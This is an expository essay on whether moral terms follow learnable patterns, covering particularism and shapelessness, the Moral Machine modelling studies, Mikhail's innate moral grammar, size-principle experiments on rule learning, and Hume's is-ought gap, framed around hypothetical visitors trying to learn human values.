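Margaret Little, another particularist, gives examples of how varied cruelty can be. Someone might kick a dog, make fun of a person who is easily hurt, or forget to ask a friend to a party. The pain of a spinal tap, in which a doctor puts a needle into the lower back to draw off fluid, is not cruel. An outsider who had these examples might try the following rules:

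- *Cruelty is causing pain.* The spinal tap is a counterexample.
- *Cruelty is causing pain that does the sufferer no good.* But someone who beats a proud opponent at chess may do this without being cruel.
- *Cruelty is causing such pain on purpose.* This clears the chess player, but it also clears the person who forgot the invitation.
- *Cruelty is causing pain because one cares less about it than one should.* This is closer, but "should" is a moral word, and the outsider does not know how much people should care.

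More detail can also reverse a verdict several times. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing to share chocolate with a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but it might be kind if her teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt her feelings too, sharing might be kinder.

None of this proves that every rule would fail. McDowell claimed only that there *might* be no pattern, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that there is none. Cullity points out in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), a pair of papers by him and Holton, that the argument relies on the non-moral concepts people happen to have. The visitors might have concepts we lack, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that no possible non-moral concept covers exactly the cruel acts.

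Väyrynen distinguishes a weak version of shapelessness from a strong one. In the weak version, the meaning of "cruel" contains no non-moral rule, so nobody could find one just by understanding the word. Someone might still discover one by investigation, just as chemists discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O long after people knew what "water" meant. In the strong version, cruel acts have no non-moral similarity to discover. Only the strong version would prevent visitors with a good list of cruel acts and plenty of time from finding a pattern.

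### A complete table with no short rule

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. If one lie is wrong and another is not, they must also differ in some other way, such as who was deceived or why. Philosophers express this by saying that the moral supervenes on the non-moral.

Supervenience guarantees that a complete table could pair a full non-moral description of every possible situation with the correct verdict, and that no description would appear with two different verdicts. Holton notes that particularists can accept that such a table exists. But it would be infinitely long, because there are infinitely many possible actions, so he defines particularism as the view that no *finite* set of finite principles gives all the correct verdicts.

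The verdicts in such a table need not follow a rule. Suppose situations differed in only 20 yes-or-no features, which would make 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible situations. Someone could toss a coin to decide the verdict for each one. Supervenience would hold, because situations with the same features would always get the same verdict. But writing the verdicts down would almost certainly take about a million bits, and a person who had seen half of them could only guess at the rest. A table that followed the rule "wrong if feature 7 is present and feature 12 is absent" would also satisfy supervenience, but it could be described in one line.

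### The argument from learning

People do not learn morality by memorizing a table. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, take this as evidence that moral terms follow a pattern. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn a moral term from a finite number of cases.
2. They can then apply it correctly to new cases.
3. They could do this only if the cases shared something that they had picked up on.
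4. So the cases to which the term applies have a non-moral pattern.

The pattern may be very complicated, and describing it may require the word "or". Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no single feature in common, only overlapping similarities. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all games might still share the feature of having *F*, *G* or *H*. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, considers the objection that this is too easy, since any four games share the feature of being one of those four. But a description containing "or" captures a real pattern if it is much shorter than a list of everything it covers.

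The first premise is hard to deny, but a learner has more to work with than the cases. Children may dislike screams and pay attention to faces before anyone teaches them the word "cruel". Some of what they end up knowing may come from these dispositions rather than from the cases.

The second premise is plausible for everyday cases, on which people largely agree, but they agree much less about unusual ones. If people are reliable only about everyday cases, the argument shows only that everyday cases have a pattern. People can also agree and be wrong, as whole societies were about slavery. A child may then be learning a pattern in what people *call* wrong. That pattern would be more useful to visitors who wanted to know human values than to those who wanted moral truth.

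Most of the debate is about the third premise. Dancy argues that people can learn a term without finding anything common to all its cases, and he appeals to the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes. People in her experiments were quicker to identify robins as birds than to identify penguins as birds. This suggests that they compare an animal with typical birds instead of checking for a feature that every bird has.

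But an outsider could use prototypes too. Five features are typical of birds: flight, feathers, wings, a beak and laying eggs. A rule that requires any three of them includes the penguin, which lacks only flight, and excludes the bat, which has only flight and wings. If people judge cruelty in a similar way, cruel acts may have a short description even though no feature is common to all of them. Tsu's example, jade, also has a short description. The word covers two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions, but an outsider with a laboratory would need only the rule "jadeite or nephrite".

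Jay Garfield raises a different problem, which is that a pattern people can learn should be fairly simple, yet nobody has managed to state this one. A possible answer is that people can follow a pattern they cannot state, just as most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to say which rule it breaks. Statistical models that predict moral verdicts also pick up patterns that nobody has written down.

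There is a mathematical reason to think that successful learners rely on some pattern. Suppose the correct rule takes at most 1,000 bits to write in the learner's language. There are fewer than 2<sup>1001</sup> rules that short. A rule that gets more than 1% of cases wrong has less than a 0.99<sup>*m*</sup> chance of fitting *m* cases picked at random. The chance that *any* such rule fits them all is therefore less than

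2<sup>1001</sup> × 0.99<sup>*m*</sup>,

which falls below 1% when *m* is about 70,000. After that many correct verdicts, a learner with enough time could search for any rule of 1,000 bits or less that fitted them all. It would almost certainly be right about at least 99% of further cases of the same kind. In the table filled in by coin tosses, by contrast, 70,000 verdicts would reveal nothing about the other 980,000 or so.

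So a person who learns "cruel" from examples and then uses it well is probably relying on a pattern. But the calculation depends on how long the rule is in the *learner's* language, and a rule that is short for a human child might be extremely long for the visitors.

### Patterns that depend on human reactions

McDowell thinks that people can learn moral terms because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. They have similar interests and feelings, find similar things funny, and are outraged by similar things. On this view, the acts we call cruel need not resemble each other except in how they strike us. Similarly, a pun and a man slipping on a banana skin seem to have little in common except that people laugh at both.

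Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that people apply words because of how things are. If cruel acts were a jumble with no common pattern, it would be incredible that people's reactions picked them out so consistently. Tsu answers that whether things form a jumble depends on which similarities count. The two kinds of jade, for example, are alike by some measures and very different by others.

They are surely right that something about the acts sets off the reactions, but it may be impossible to say briefly what that is without describing the people who react. A brain is finite, so a finite program could in principle reproduce every verdict it would give. But most of that program might describe human psychology, with very little about cruelty. The definition of "cruel" might take one line in a language with a built-in command for "how a typical human would feel about this", but the visitors would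 have to write that command themselves, and it might be enormous.

How much an outsider lacks depends on how different the outsider is. Tsu imagines an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese onlookers see an act of filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, while a foreigner might watch it several times without understanding why anyone would call it that. But the foreigner may only need to be told that the man wants to amuse his parents and help them forget their age. Most foreigners would understand this explanation because they care about their own parents, whereas the visitors might have no feelings it could appeal to.

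### A principle for every verdict

Holton suggests that every true moral verdict might follow from *some* finite set of true principles together with the non-moral facts, even though no single finite set gives all the verdicts. In the same way, everyone has a mother, though no one person is everyone's mother. Holton calls this view principled particularism.

An example from Jackson, Pettit and Smith shows how a moral verdict might change as we learn more. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge that it was wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first verdict. Holton's principles avoid contradicting each other because each has an unspoken clause, "and that's it", which means that no other principle overrides it in this case. "Breaking a promise is wrong, if that's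 it" remains true when a life is at stake, because another principle then applies and the clause is not met.

Principles like these can justify a verdict, but Holton accepts that they don't help much in finding one, since nobody can be sure which set to start from. The visitors would have the same problem, because to apply the principle about promises, they would need to know that nothing else in the situation mattered, which is a large part of what they are trying to learn.

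Holton compares morality with arithmetic. Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of true axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic, yet nobody concludes that arithmetic is unlearnable. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that morality would be unlearnable without a complete set of principles. But a few rules are enough for almost everything people do with numbers, and the visitors would surely know that 7 + 5 = 12. If moral principles were incomplete only in the way that arithmetic's axioms are, a few of them might cover most of morality, which would help the visitors.

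### Whether moral terms are unusual

Väyrynen argues that even if moral terms are shapeless, this shows little about morality, because many other terms seem to be shapeless too. For example, it is hard to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the word "painful" or a near synonym. Philosophers have also struggled to define "horse" and "red". Shapelessness may therefore be due to a general fact about language that has nothing to do with values.

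That makes moral terms less mysterious, but it doesn't give the visitors a way to learn them. Visitors who had never seen a horse could probably learn which animals we call horses from enough photographs, without having any human feelings about horses. They would have much more trouble learning "funny" from a list of jokes if nothing ever amused them. If "cruel" is like "horse", the visitors need only examples, but if it is like "funny", they may also need to know how people react. Väyrynen's argument does not settle which of the two "cruel" resembles more.

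He also suggests that some moral terms look shapeless only because their standards shift with context. An old redwood and an old bumblebee are very different ages, but "old" follows a simple rule once we know what kind of thing is being discussed. "Selfish" may work the same way. Suppose that in some context, people count as selfish if they take happiness for themselves when they could have given others at least 10 units more. Someone who takes 5 units instead of giving others 20 is then selfish, because the difference is 15, but someone who takes 5 instead of giving others 12 is not, because the difference is only 7.

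An outsider could apply this rule without disapproving of selfishness, but would still have to learn from people where the threshold lies in each context. Terms like "morally good" are harder, because they may combine several considerations, such as welfare, desert and justice. The outsider would then need to know how much weight each carries.

### What an outsider would need besides verdicts

If the strong version of shapelessness is true, the visitors could read every court judgment and advice column ever written, know which acts people called cruel, and still have no reliable way to judge a new one. To do that, they would also need the human reactions behind the verdicts, or something with the same function.

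As a substitute, the visitors could ask a person about each new case. They could also use a working model of human psychology, perhaps built from brain scans or from records of what makes people flinch, cry or comfort each other. The model would not have to feel anything, just as a doctor does not have to feel sick to predict that a drug will make a patient sick.

A large enough collection of verdicts might be enough to build the model, because each verdict is evidence about the mind that gave it. But by the same calculation as before, finding a model that takes a million bits to write down could require about 70 million verdicts and an enormous amount of searching. A model built only from verdicts about everyday acts might still fail on strange acts.

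Visitors with no information about people could not use any of these substitutes. They could judge cruelty as we do only if their own reactions happened to be like ours.

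## How far short rules reproduce human moral judgements

Researchers can test whether moral verdicts follow a pattern by writing down a rule, collecting verdicts from many people, and counting how many the rule predicts. If a short rule accurately predicts verdicts on cases its makers didn't use to build it, then it is a compact description of at least some human moral judgements.

### Fifteen million answers about a car

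The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must kill one of two groups, and the visitor chooses which. The groups can include twenty kinds of character, such as a girl, an old man, a doctor, a criminal and a cat. People in more than 200 countries have given about forty million answers.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used 15,226,477 of these answers, all about an empty car that could hit either of two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model gives each side a value:

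V(side) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub>*n*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *λ*<sub>*m*</sub>*f*<sub>*m*</sub>.

Here *n*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of characters of kind *i* on that side, and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of one such character. Each *f*<sub>*m*</sub> is 1 if general principle *m* applies to the side and 0 otherwise, and *λ*<sub>*m*</sub> is the weight of that principle. One of the model's two principles counts against saving a group if the car would have to swerve to save it, and the other counts against pedestrians who are crossing illegally. With twenty kinds of character, the model has 22 weights in total.

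The model then turns the two values into a probability:

P(save left) = e<sup>V(left)</sup> / (e<sup>V(left)</sup> + e<sup>V(right)</sup>).

If the values are equal, the probability is 50%. If the left side is ahead by 1, it is about 73%.

Agrawal and his colleagues fitted the weights to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested the model on the rest, where it predicted 75.6% of the answers. They also trained a neural network, a statistical model with over 3,000 adjustable numbers, which could combine the same facts about each dilemma in any way that improved its predictions. It predicted 76.8%, only 1.2 percentage points more.

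People disagree, so a model that doesn't know who is answering can't predict every answer. If 70% of people would spare the girl in some dilemma, the model can be right about that dilemma at most 70% of the time. A table of the majority answer to every dilemma was right 80.4% of the time. This is probably too high an estimate of the limit, because the researchers tested the table on the same answers they had used to fill it in. If only one person had answered a dilemma, the table would automatically be right about it. Even measured against this estimate, the model with 22 weights covers 25.6 of the 30.4 percentage points between tossing a coin and using the table, or about 84%.

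### Using the network to find missing rules

The network's small lead suggested that the simple model was missing something. The largest gaps between the simple model's predictions and people's answers are an unreliable guide to what it was missing, because with so many dilemmas these gaps are often flukes. In the most extreme case, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 very similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the humans. The simple model had predicted 11.5% for the extreme case and the network 16.8%, so the error was almost certainly in the data.

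Agrawal and his colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network instead of with the raw answers. Suppose the answers *y* consist of a true pattern *f* plus random noise with variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and the simple model predicts *g*. The average squared gap between the answers and the model is then

E[(*y* − *g*)<sup>2</sup>] = E[(*f* − *g*)<sup>2</sup>] + σ<sup>2</sup>.

The noise adds to the gap however good the model is. If *h* is the network's prediction, the gap between the network and the model is

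E[(*h* − *g*)<sup>2</sup>] = E[(*f* − *g*)<sup>2</sup>] + E[2(*f* − *g*)(*h* − *f*) + (*h* − *f*)<sup>2</sup>].

The network is the better guide when the last term is smaller than σ<sup>2</sup>, which happens once it has learned from enough answers. The researchers could not measure this directly, so they took the network's lead over the simple model as a sign that they had enough data. The method cannot detect a mistake that both models make, because it will not show up as a gap between them.

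*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the study, describes a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally. The car could instead swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. The simple model predicted that 41.1% of people would save the woman, and the network predicted 79.7%. The actual figure was 77.9%.

Some invented weights show what went wrong. Suppose the woman is worth 1 and the cat 0.2, with a penalty of 0.8 for crossing illegally and 0.3 for making the car swerve. The woman's side is then worth 1 − 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is less than the cat's 0.2, so the model gives her a 43% chance of being saved. The two penalties add up to more than the difference in value between the woman and the cat. Most people seem to think that illegal crossing and swerving hardly matter when the choice is between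 a human and an animal. Adding a principle worth 1.7 for saving humans over animals raises her chance to 80%.

The researchers made these repairs in four rounds. They began with six contrasts: humans and animals, old and young, fat and fit, male and female, high and low status, and larger and smaller groups. Later they added contrasts involving doctors and pregnant women, and then combinations of these with swerving and crossing. They stopped when the readable model matched the network.

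| Model | Weights | Answers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Swerving and illegal crossing only | 2 | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 20 | 71.9% |
| Characters and both principles | 22 | 75.6% |
| The same with six contrasts | 28 | 76.0% |
| Final readable model | 211 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 76.8% |
| Table of majority answers | one entry for each dilemma | 80.4% |

The final model is much longer than the one it started from, but it is still short. Each weight takes about 11 bits to record to three decimal places, so all 211 fit in less than 300 bytes. By comparison, the Moral Machine has shown people millions of different dilemmas. Going from 22 weights to 211 improves accuracy by only 1.2 points.

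Finding the repairs took human judgement. The researchers also tried an automatic method, which started with 1,562 features and combinations of features and repeatedly discarded those that made no clear difference. It kept 181 and predicted 75.8% of the answers, fewer than the model with 28 weights. A person looking at the dilemmas can notice that one group is old and the other young. A program that builds this contrast from individual characters has to combine at least twenty facts at once, because the contrast depends on who is on both sides of the road.

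### New experiments on three of the effects

A rule found by searching through data may describe chance patterns in that data. Agrawal and his colleagues therefore recruited 2,086 people online to test three effects, and registered their predictions beforehand.

The clearest effect was that participants saved criminals less often than ordinary men, old men and homeless men, in all 18 comparisons. When a car was heading for a man who was crossing legally, 89% of participants saved him instead of a dog, but only 65% did so if he was a criminal. In the original Moral Machine data, only 37% saved a criminal who was in the car's path and crossing illegally.

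Another effect appeared when there was no crossing signal, which left responsibility unclear. If a car was heading for a man and could hit a woman instead, 14% of participants spared him, well below the 25% average of the results for legal and illegal crossings. People seemed to treat him almost as if he had broken the law. When the car was heading for a woman, 55% spared her, close to the corresponding average of 50%. The researchers suggest that people use an unclear situation to justify the choice they already prefer. All eight of their predictions about this effect held.

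The third effect, about children, is less secure. When the car was heading for a boy who was crossing illegally, 64% of people in the Moral Machine data spared him over an old man. When a man was added to each side, only 52% spared the boy's side. The basic model cannot explain this drop, because the two extra men cancel out. Perhaps people excuse a child for crossing illegally only when no adult is with them. In the new experiment, three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, and the paper reports the effect as confirmed. But its table of results shows more people saving the child when an adult was present. Either the column headings are swapped or the new results contradict the old ones.

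### What the car dilemmas leave out

The website's designers decided which facts could vary. Nobody in these dilemmas has made a promise, told a lie or hurt a friend's feelings, and everyone knows exactly who will die. The network received only the facts the designers had included, so it could not discover that anything else mattered. A rule that works for these dilemmas may be useless for judging whether forgetting to invite a friend is cruel.

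The designers also supplied the categories, and a few hundred bytes of weights are a complete rule only for someone who can already recognize a criminal, a doctor or an illegal crossing. In terms of conditional complexity, the study shows that people's answers have a short description *given* these categories. Visitors to Earth could learn to recognize a cat fairly easily, but they would need to understand human law to recognize a criminal.

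The model predicts people's preferences, which may themselves be wrong. Its weight for a large man is 0.165, less than half the 0.339 for an ordinary man. A criminal's weight is −0.093, so adding a criminal to a group makes people slightly less likely to save it. Few people would say that large men deserve less protection, though some may think criminals do. A model that predicted these answers more accurately would reproduce such prejudices more closely.

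### One person's weights from eight answers

The ceiling of 80.4% applies to models that make the same prediction for everyone. A model that used information about the person answering could do better, but a typical session on the Moral Machine has only 13 dilemmas, which is very little evidence about one person's weights.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, deal with this by using what other people have answered. They describe each character by more general features, such as being young, female or a doctor, and assume that a person's weights for these features vary around the average of a group:

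*w*<sub>*i*</sub> ~ Normal(*w*<sup>*g*</sup>, Σ<sup>*g*</sup>).

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> are the weights of person *i* and *w*<sup>*g*</sup> are the group's average weights. Σ<sup>*g*</sup> describes how much people in the group differ and which weights tend to go together. If people who care a lot about infants usually care a lot about pregnant women too, a person's answer about one is also evidence of how much they care about the other. The model is called hierarchical because it estimates the group's values and each member's values at the same time.

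A simplified example shows how the borrowing works. Suppose the group's average weight for youth is 1, with a variance of 1 between people. One person's answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 3, but so few answers are unreliable, and this estimate has a variance of 3. The best combined estimate counts each figure in proportion to its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance:

(1 × 1 + 3 × ⅓) / (1 + ⅓) = 1.5.

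The result stays close to the group's average until the person has given enough answers to move it.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues fitted it to the first eight answers from each person in groups of 4 to 128, then predicted each person's other five. It did better than models that gave everyone the same weights and better than a model fitted to each person separately. Its accuracy rose with the size of the group, while the separately fitted model's did not. In another test, 1,727 Americans took longer over the dilemmas that were hardest to predict with the model. This suggests that its weights reflect something about how people decide, although almost any reasonable measure of difficulty might show the same pattern.

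The model can infer something useful about a person from eight answers only because it already has answers from other people. If the visitors used their own species as the group, they would start from the wrong average. With only a few human answers, their estimates would stay near that average, and they might not realize how wrong it was.

### What children know without being taught

Children also have to learn morality from limited evidence, and one explanation of how they manage is that they are born with some moral knowledge. The legal scholar John Mikhail defends this view in *Universal moral grammar* (2007), where he proposes that humans have an innate moral faculty similar in some ways to Noam Chomsky's proposed innate language faculty.

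Mikhail's main examples are trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man in front of it. Either way, one person dies instead of five, but people are much more willing to switch the trolley than to push the man. Mikhail explains this with two legal rules that people follow without being able to state them. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without the victim's consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harm as a side effect of achieving something good, but not as the means. Pushing the man uses his body as the means, whereas the death on the other track is a side effect.

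Mikhail's argument that such knowledge is innate, the argument from the poverty of the moral stimulus, goes roughly like this:

1. Young children make subtle moral distinctions.
2. Adults hardly ever teach them these distinctions.
3. The examples children come across are too few and too ambiguous for general learning abilities to supply the distinctions.
4. So children are born with some of their moral knowledge.

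The second premise has some support from studies of conversations between parents and young children, which find little explicit teaching of moral rules. Most of that teaching consists of orders such as "no!" and "don't!". The philosopher Chandra Sripada has criticized the argument. Mikhail (2008) replies in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* that Sripada seems to assume children need to learn only simple commands, such as to share their toys, and argues that what children know is much more complex.

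*The contact principle and utilitarian moral judgments in young children* (Pellizzoni, Siegal and Surian, 2010) reports an experiment that supports the first premise. The researchers asked 207 preschool children and 28 adults about hurting one person to save five others. Most of the children, aged 3 to 5, favoured stepping in, but not when it meant hurting five people to save one. Most accepted stepping in only if the rescuer did not have to touch the victim and meant the harm to bring about the greater good. Their answers were very similar to those adults had given in other studies.

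This shows that the distinctions appear early, but not that they are innate. By age 3, most children have heard many times that they must not hit or push, and they may have concluded from this that hurting people by touching them is especially bad.

Other results suggest that culture matters. Michelin, Pellizzoni and colleagues (2010), in *Should more be saved?*, studied 104 children and 86 adults in Italy. Slovenian-Italian children as young as 4 or 5 judged it better to save five people even when this required contact with the victim. Slovenian-Italian adults were also more likely to favour the option requiring contact than adults who spoke only Italian. Bucciarelli (2015), in *Moral dilemmas in females*, found that children were more utilitarian than adults, and explains moral judgements by reasoning rather than innate principles.

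Mikhail's defenders could answer that an innate moral grammar leaves some settings open, just as the language faculty lets children learn Slovenian or Italian. If so, the grammar can explain less without information about a particular community.

If Mikhail is right, visitors without a human inheritance would lack what lets children learn moral rules so quickly. They might still learn the same rules from many more examples. The two rules Mikhail uses to explain judgements about trolley problems are short, so visitors could also read them in a law book. His theory explains why a short moral rule might be easy for every human child to learn but hard for anyone else to discover.

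### Learning rules from a few violations

The third premise of Mikhail's argument is the most doubtful, because people can learn more from a few examples than one might expect. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains this by the "size principle". If several rules fit the examples, the one that covers the fewest cases gets the most support. The same principle helps to explain how children learn words.

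Suppose a child sees four people get into trouble for dropping litter. The rule might forbid dropping litter, or it might also forbid leaving litter that someone else dropped. If the broader rule covers twice as many possible violations, and the child sees violations picked at random, then each example had only a 1 in 2 chance of being a case of dropping. The chance of four in a row is 1 in 16. Under the narrower rule it is certain. The four examples therefore make the narrower rule 16 times as likely, relative to the broader one, as it was before. In general, *n* examples multiply the relative odds of the narrower rule by

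(size of the broader rule / size of the narrower rule)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If nobody seems to get into trouble for leaving litter, the child can infer without being told that it is allowed.

In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested whether people reason this way about who a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions of the experiment, the inhabitants belonged to two groups, Hibbles and Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. The adults then saw four members of one group wearing ribbons and learned that each was breaking a rule. The experiment tested whether they thought the rule applied only to that group or to everyone.

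The researchers varied how much of the population belonged to the group that supplied the examples. If ribbons were forbidden to everyone, it would be a strange coincidence for all four rule-breakers to be Glerks when Glerks are 20% of the population, but not when they are 80%. As the size principle predicts, participants were more likely to limit the rule to the group when the group was small. They did so in 54% of the usable trials when the group was 20% of the population, 45% when it was half, and 43% when it was 80%. When the island had only one group, participants had to decide whether the rule covered a visitor from elsewhere, and they limited it to the islanders in 19% of trials.

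People moved in the right direction, but much less than they should have mathematically. For the smallest group, the four examples should multiply the odds of a limited rule by 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625, which would make that rule more than 99% likely for someone who started with even odds. Partington and colleagues also found that people preferred inclusive rules more than an unbiased statistical learner would. So the participants already expected rules to be inclusive, which is the opposite of the tribal bias that some psychologists think is natural.

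The researchers ran a simpler version with 120 children. Those aged 7 and 8 used the statistics, but those aged 5 and 6 mostly applied the rule to everyone, whatever the proportions. This casts some doubt on the claim that statistical learning explains what children know at 3. But the younger children may have found this task too hard, since other experiments suggest that 3- and 4-year-olds use similar statistics to work out what someone likes.

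Expectations learned from earlier rules may explain some of what the size principle does not. In one of the earlier experiments, a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome was enough for people to conclude that a rule forbade causing it but did not forbid allowing it. The size principle supports only a weak inference from one example. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people have noticed that most rules forbid causing an outcome but not allowing it, and expect the next rule to do the same. An innate bias would produce the same behaviour, so this result alone can't show which explanation is right.

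These experiments are somewhat encouraging for the visitors, since the size principle is a general fact about evidence and works for any learner. But someone still had to give a verdict by pointing at the ribbons and saying they were against the rule. The participants also knew in advance which kinds of rule were worth considering, and a rule about ribbons is not obviously a moral rule. The experiments weaken Mikhail's third premise by showing that people can learn subtle limits from a few examples, but they don't show that children learn about harm this way.

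### Harm, convention and infants

The psychologist Elliot Turiel thinks children can tell that an action is wrong by looking at what it does to the victim. If so, they may not need anyone else to judge it for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he and his colleagues told children about harmful misbehaviour, such as hitting another child, and misbehaviour that only broke a convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. They asked the children whether each action was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school.

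By their fourth birthday, most children gave different answers for the two kinds of rule. They said hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and at other schools too, because it hurts. They said wearing pyjamas would be fine if the teacher changed the rule. This counts against the older view that young children equate being wrong with being punished.

Turiel believes that children work out for themselves, from experiences of harm, that hitting is wrong. If so, the visitors might do the same by watching one another, without any human data. But the children presumably disliked pain and may already have cared about other children's pain. Visitors without any such concern could see the same blow and learn only that it hurts, not that it is wrong.

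The experiments also used cases that the researchers considered clear. Richard Shweder, Jonathan Haidt and others have argued that people in non-Western cultures treat many things besides harm, injustice and violations of rights as moral matters. Visitors who learned morality only from harm might therefore learn a part of it that many cultures share but miss much of what particular cultures believe. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether those beliefs are true, which Turiel's test cannot show because it only distinguishes moral judgements from other judgements.

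A large replication has cast doubt on earlier studies that seemed to show that infants have some moral preference before almost any learning. In the best-known of those studies, babies watched a character struggle to climb a hill while a second character helped it up and a third pushed it down. Given a choice between the helper and the hinderer, most babies reached for the helper. Many laboratories later worked together to repeat the experiment. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports their evidence against the preference in the hill experiment, and concludes that it is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later, or does not exist.

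This removes much of the hill experiment's support for the idea of an inborn moral sense. The idea could still be true, because inherited traits can appear long after birth, as teeth do. But if a preference for helpers appears later, experience has had more time to produce it, and it is harder to say what the visitors would be missing.

### Short rules that reasoning cannot find

The earlier study by Agrawal and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much of the Moral Machine rule the visitors could guess. It tested several very simple models on 12,478,340 answers. One model gave every character the same weight, which amounts to "save the larger group". It predicted only 57.1% of the answers, partly because it can't choose between groups of the same size. Accuracy rose to 63.0% when humans and animals could have different weights, and to 73.2% when each kind of character had its own weight.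 Adding the principles about swerving and crossing illegally raised accuracy to 76.3%.

The visitors could easily think of saving the larger group, and they might also guess that humans put humans before cats. But they could not work out how people rank an athlete, an executive and a homeless person, and the separate weights account for the largest improvement. They would need those weights to learn what people prefer, but if they wanted to know what is right, they might reasonably ignore them and treat every human life as equal. They would then disagree with many of the answers, and the disagreement alone would not show who was mistaken.

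The 22 weights take up only 242 bits when recorded to three decimal places, about as much as thirty typed characters. But there are 2<sup>242</sup> possible sets of that size, and the visitors cannot tell which one is ours by reasoning alone. Each answer to a choice between two groups gives them at most one bit of information, so to identify the weights that precisely they would need at least 242 answers or some other evidence about people.

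## Whether values can be inferred from non-moral facts

A complete record of what people do would contain only facts about what happens. Anyone using it would still need a way to infer from those facts what people value, or what is right. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether moral conclusions can be drawn from such facts, and two AI researchers have proved a related result about learning what people want.

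### Hume's gap and Prior's dilemma

David Hume complained that writers on morality start with facts about God or human affairs and then suddenly begin telling people what they ought to do. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce an "ought" from claims about what is the case. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, takes this as a point about logic, that the conclusion of a valid argument cannot contain anything missing from its premises. "God commands people to rest on Sundays" does not entail "People ought to rest on Sundays" without the further premise that people ought to do what God commands, which is a moral claim. Similarly, the visitors cannot deduce that a blow is wrong from the fact that it hurts, unless they add the premise that hurting people is wrong.

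The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's claim in a 1949 book, but attacked it in 1960. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gillian Russell, reduces the attack to two arguments, which run roughly as follows:

- Tea is popular in England. So either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Tea is not popular in England. But either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot. So every New Zealander ought to be shot.

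Both arguments are valid. If the "either … or" sentence is a moral claim, then a fact about tea entails a moral claim. If it is not a moral claim, then two non-moral premises entail that every New Zealander ought to be shot. Hume seems to be wrong either way.

Pigden replies that the fact about tea would equally entail that either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander is a hedgehog. The fact guarantees the whole sentence, whatever comes after "or", so the moral words make no difference. He therefore restates Hume's claim. If a moral word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, any other word of the same grammatical type could replace it and the argument would still be valid. Prior's other argument doesn't refute this version either, because "ought" appears in one of its premises.

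Gerhard Schurz's version keeps the word "ought" and replaces what follows it. The fact about tea also entails that either tea is popular in England or every New Zealander ought to be pampered. The argument works equally well with "shot" in place of "pampered", so it gives no guidance about how to treat people.

### What facts can entail about morality

Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* gives a more general restatement using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. One world is the actual one, and some worlds count as ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. A sentence is normative if changing only which worlds count as ideal could turn it from true to false.

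Russell proves that non-normative premises do not entail a normative conclusion, with one exception. Suppose the premises are true and choosing different ideal worlds would make the conclusion false. The premises don't depend on which worlds are ideal, so they would stay true when the conclusion became false, which means the argument is invalid.

The exception is a conclusion that the premises make true whichever worlds count as ideal. Prior's "either … or" sentence is like this when tea is popular in England. George Mavrodes proposed another counterexample of this kind in 1964. It relies on the principle that people have a duty to do something only if they can do it. If nobody can travel faster than light, nobody has a duty to. Every ideal world is a possible world, so nobody does the impossible in any of them.

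The visitors could therefore derive a few moral conclusions from physics, but only ones that hold under every moral standard. Those conclusions would not help them choose between a standard that forbids torture and one that requires it.

None of this shows that there are no moral facts. As Pigden points out, Russell proves in much the same way that claims about the past do not entail substantial claims about the future, yet nobody concludes that there are no facts about the future. People still predict eclipses, using theories that explain what they have already seen. Perhaps the visitors could reach moral conclusions not by deduction but by looking for the best explanation of what happens.

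### Moral facts as explanations

Gilbert Harman argued that observations cannot support moral beliefs in the way they support scientific ones. A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber concludes that a proton went through, because the proton explains the trail. But when someone sees children tormenting a cat and judges that it is wrong, what the children did and how the onlooker's mind works seem to explain the judgement completely, with no need to assume that the act was actually wrong.

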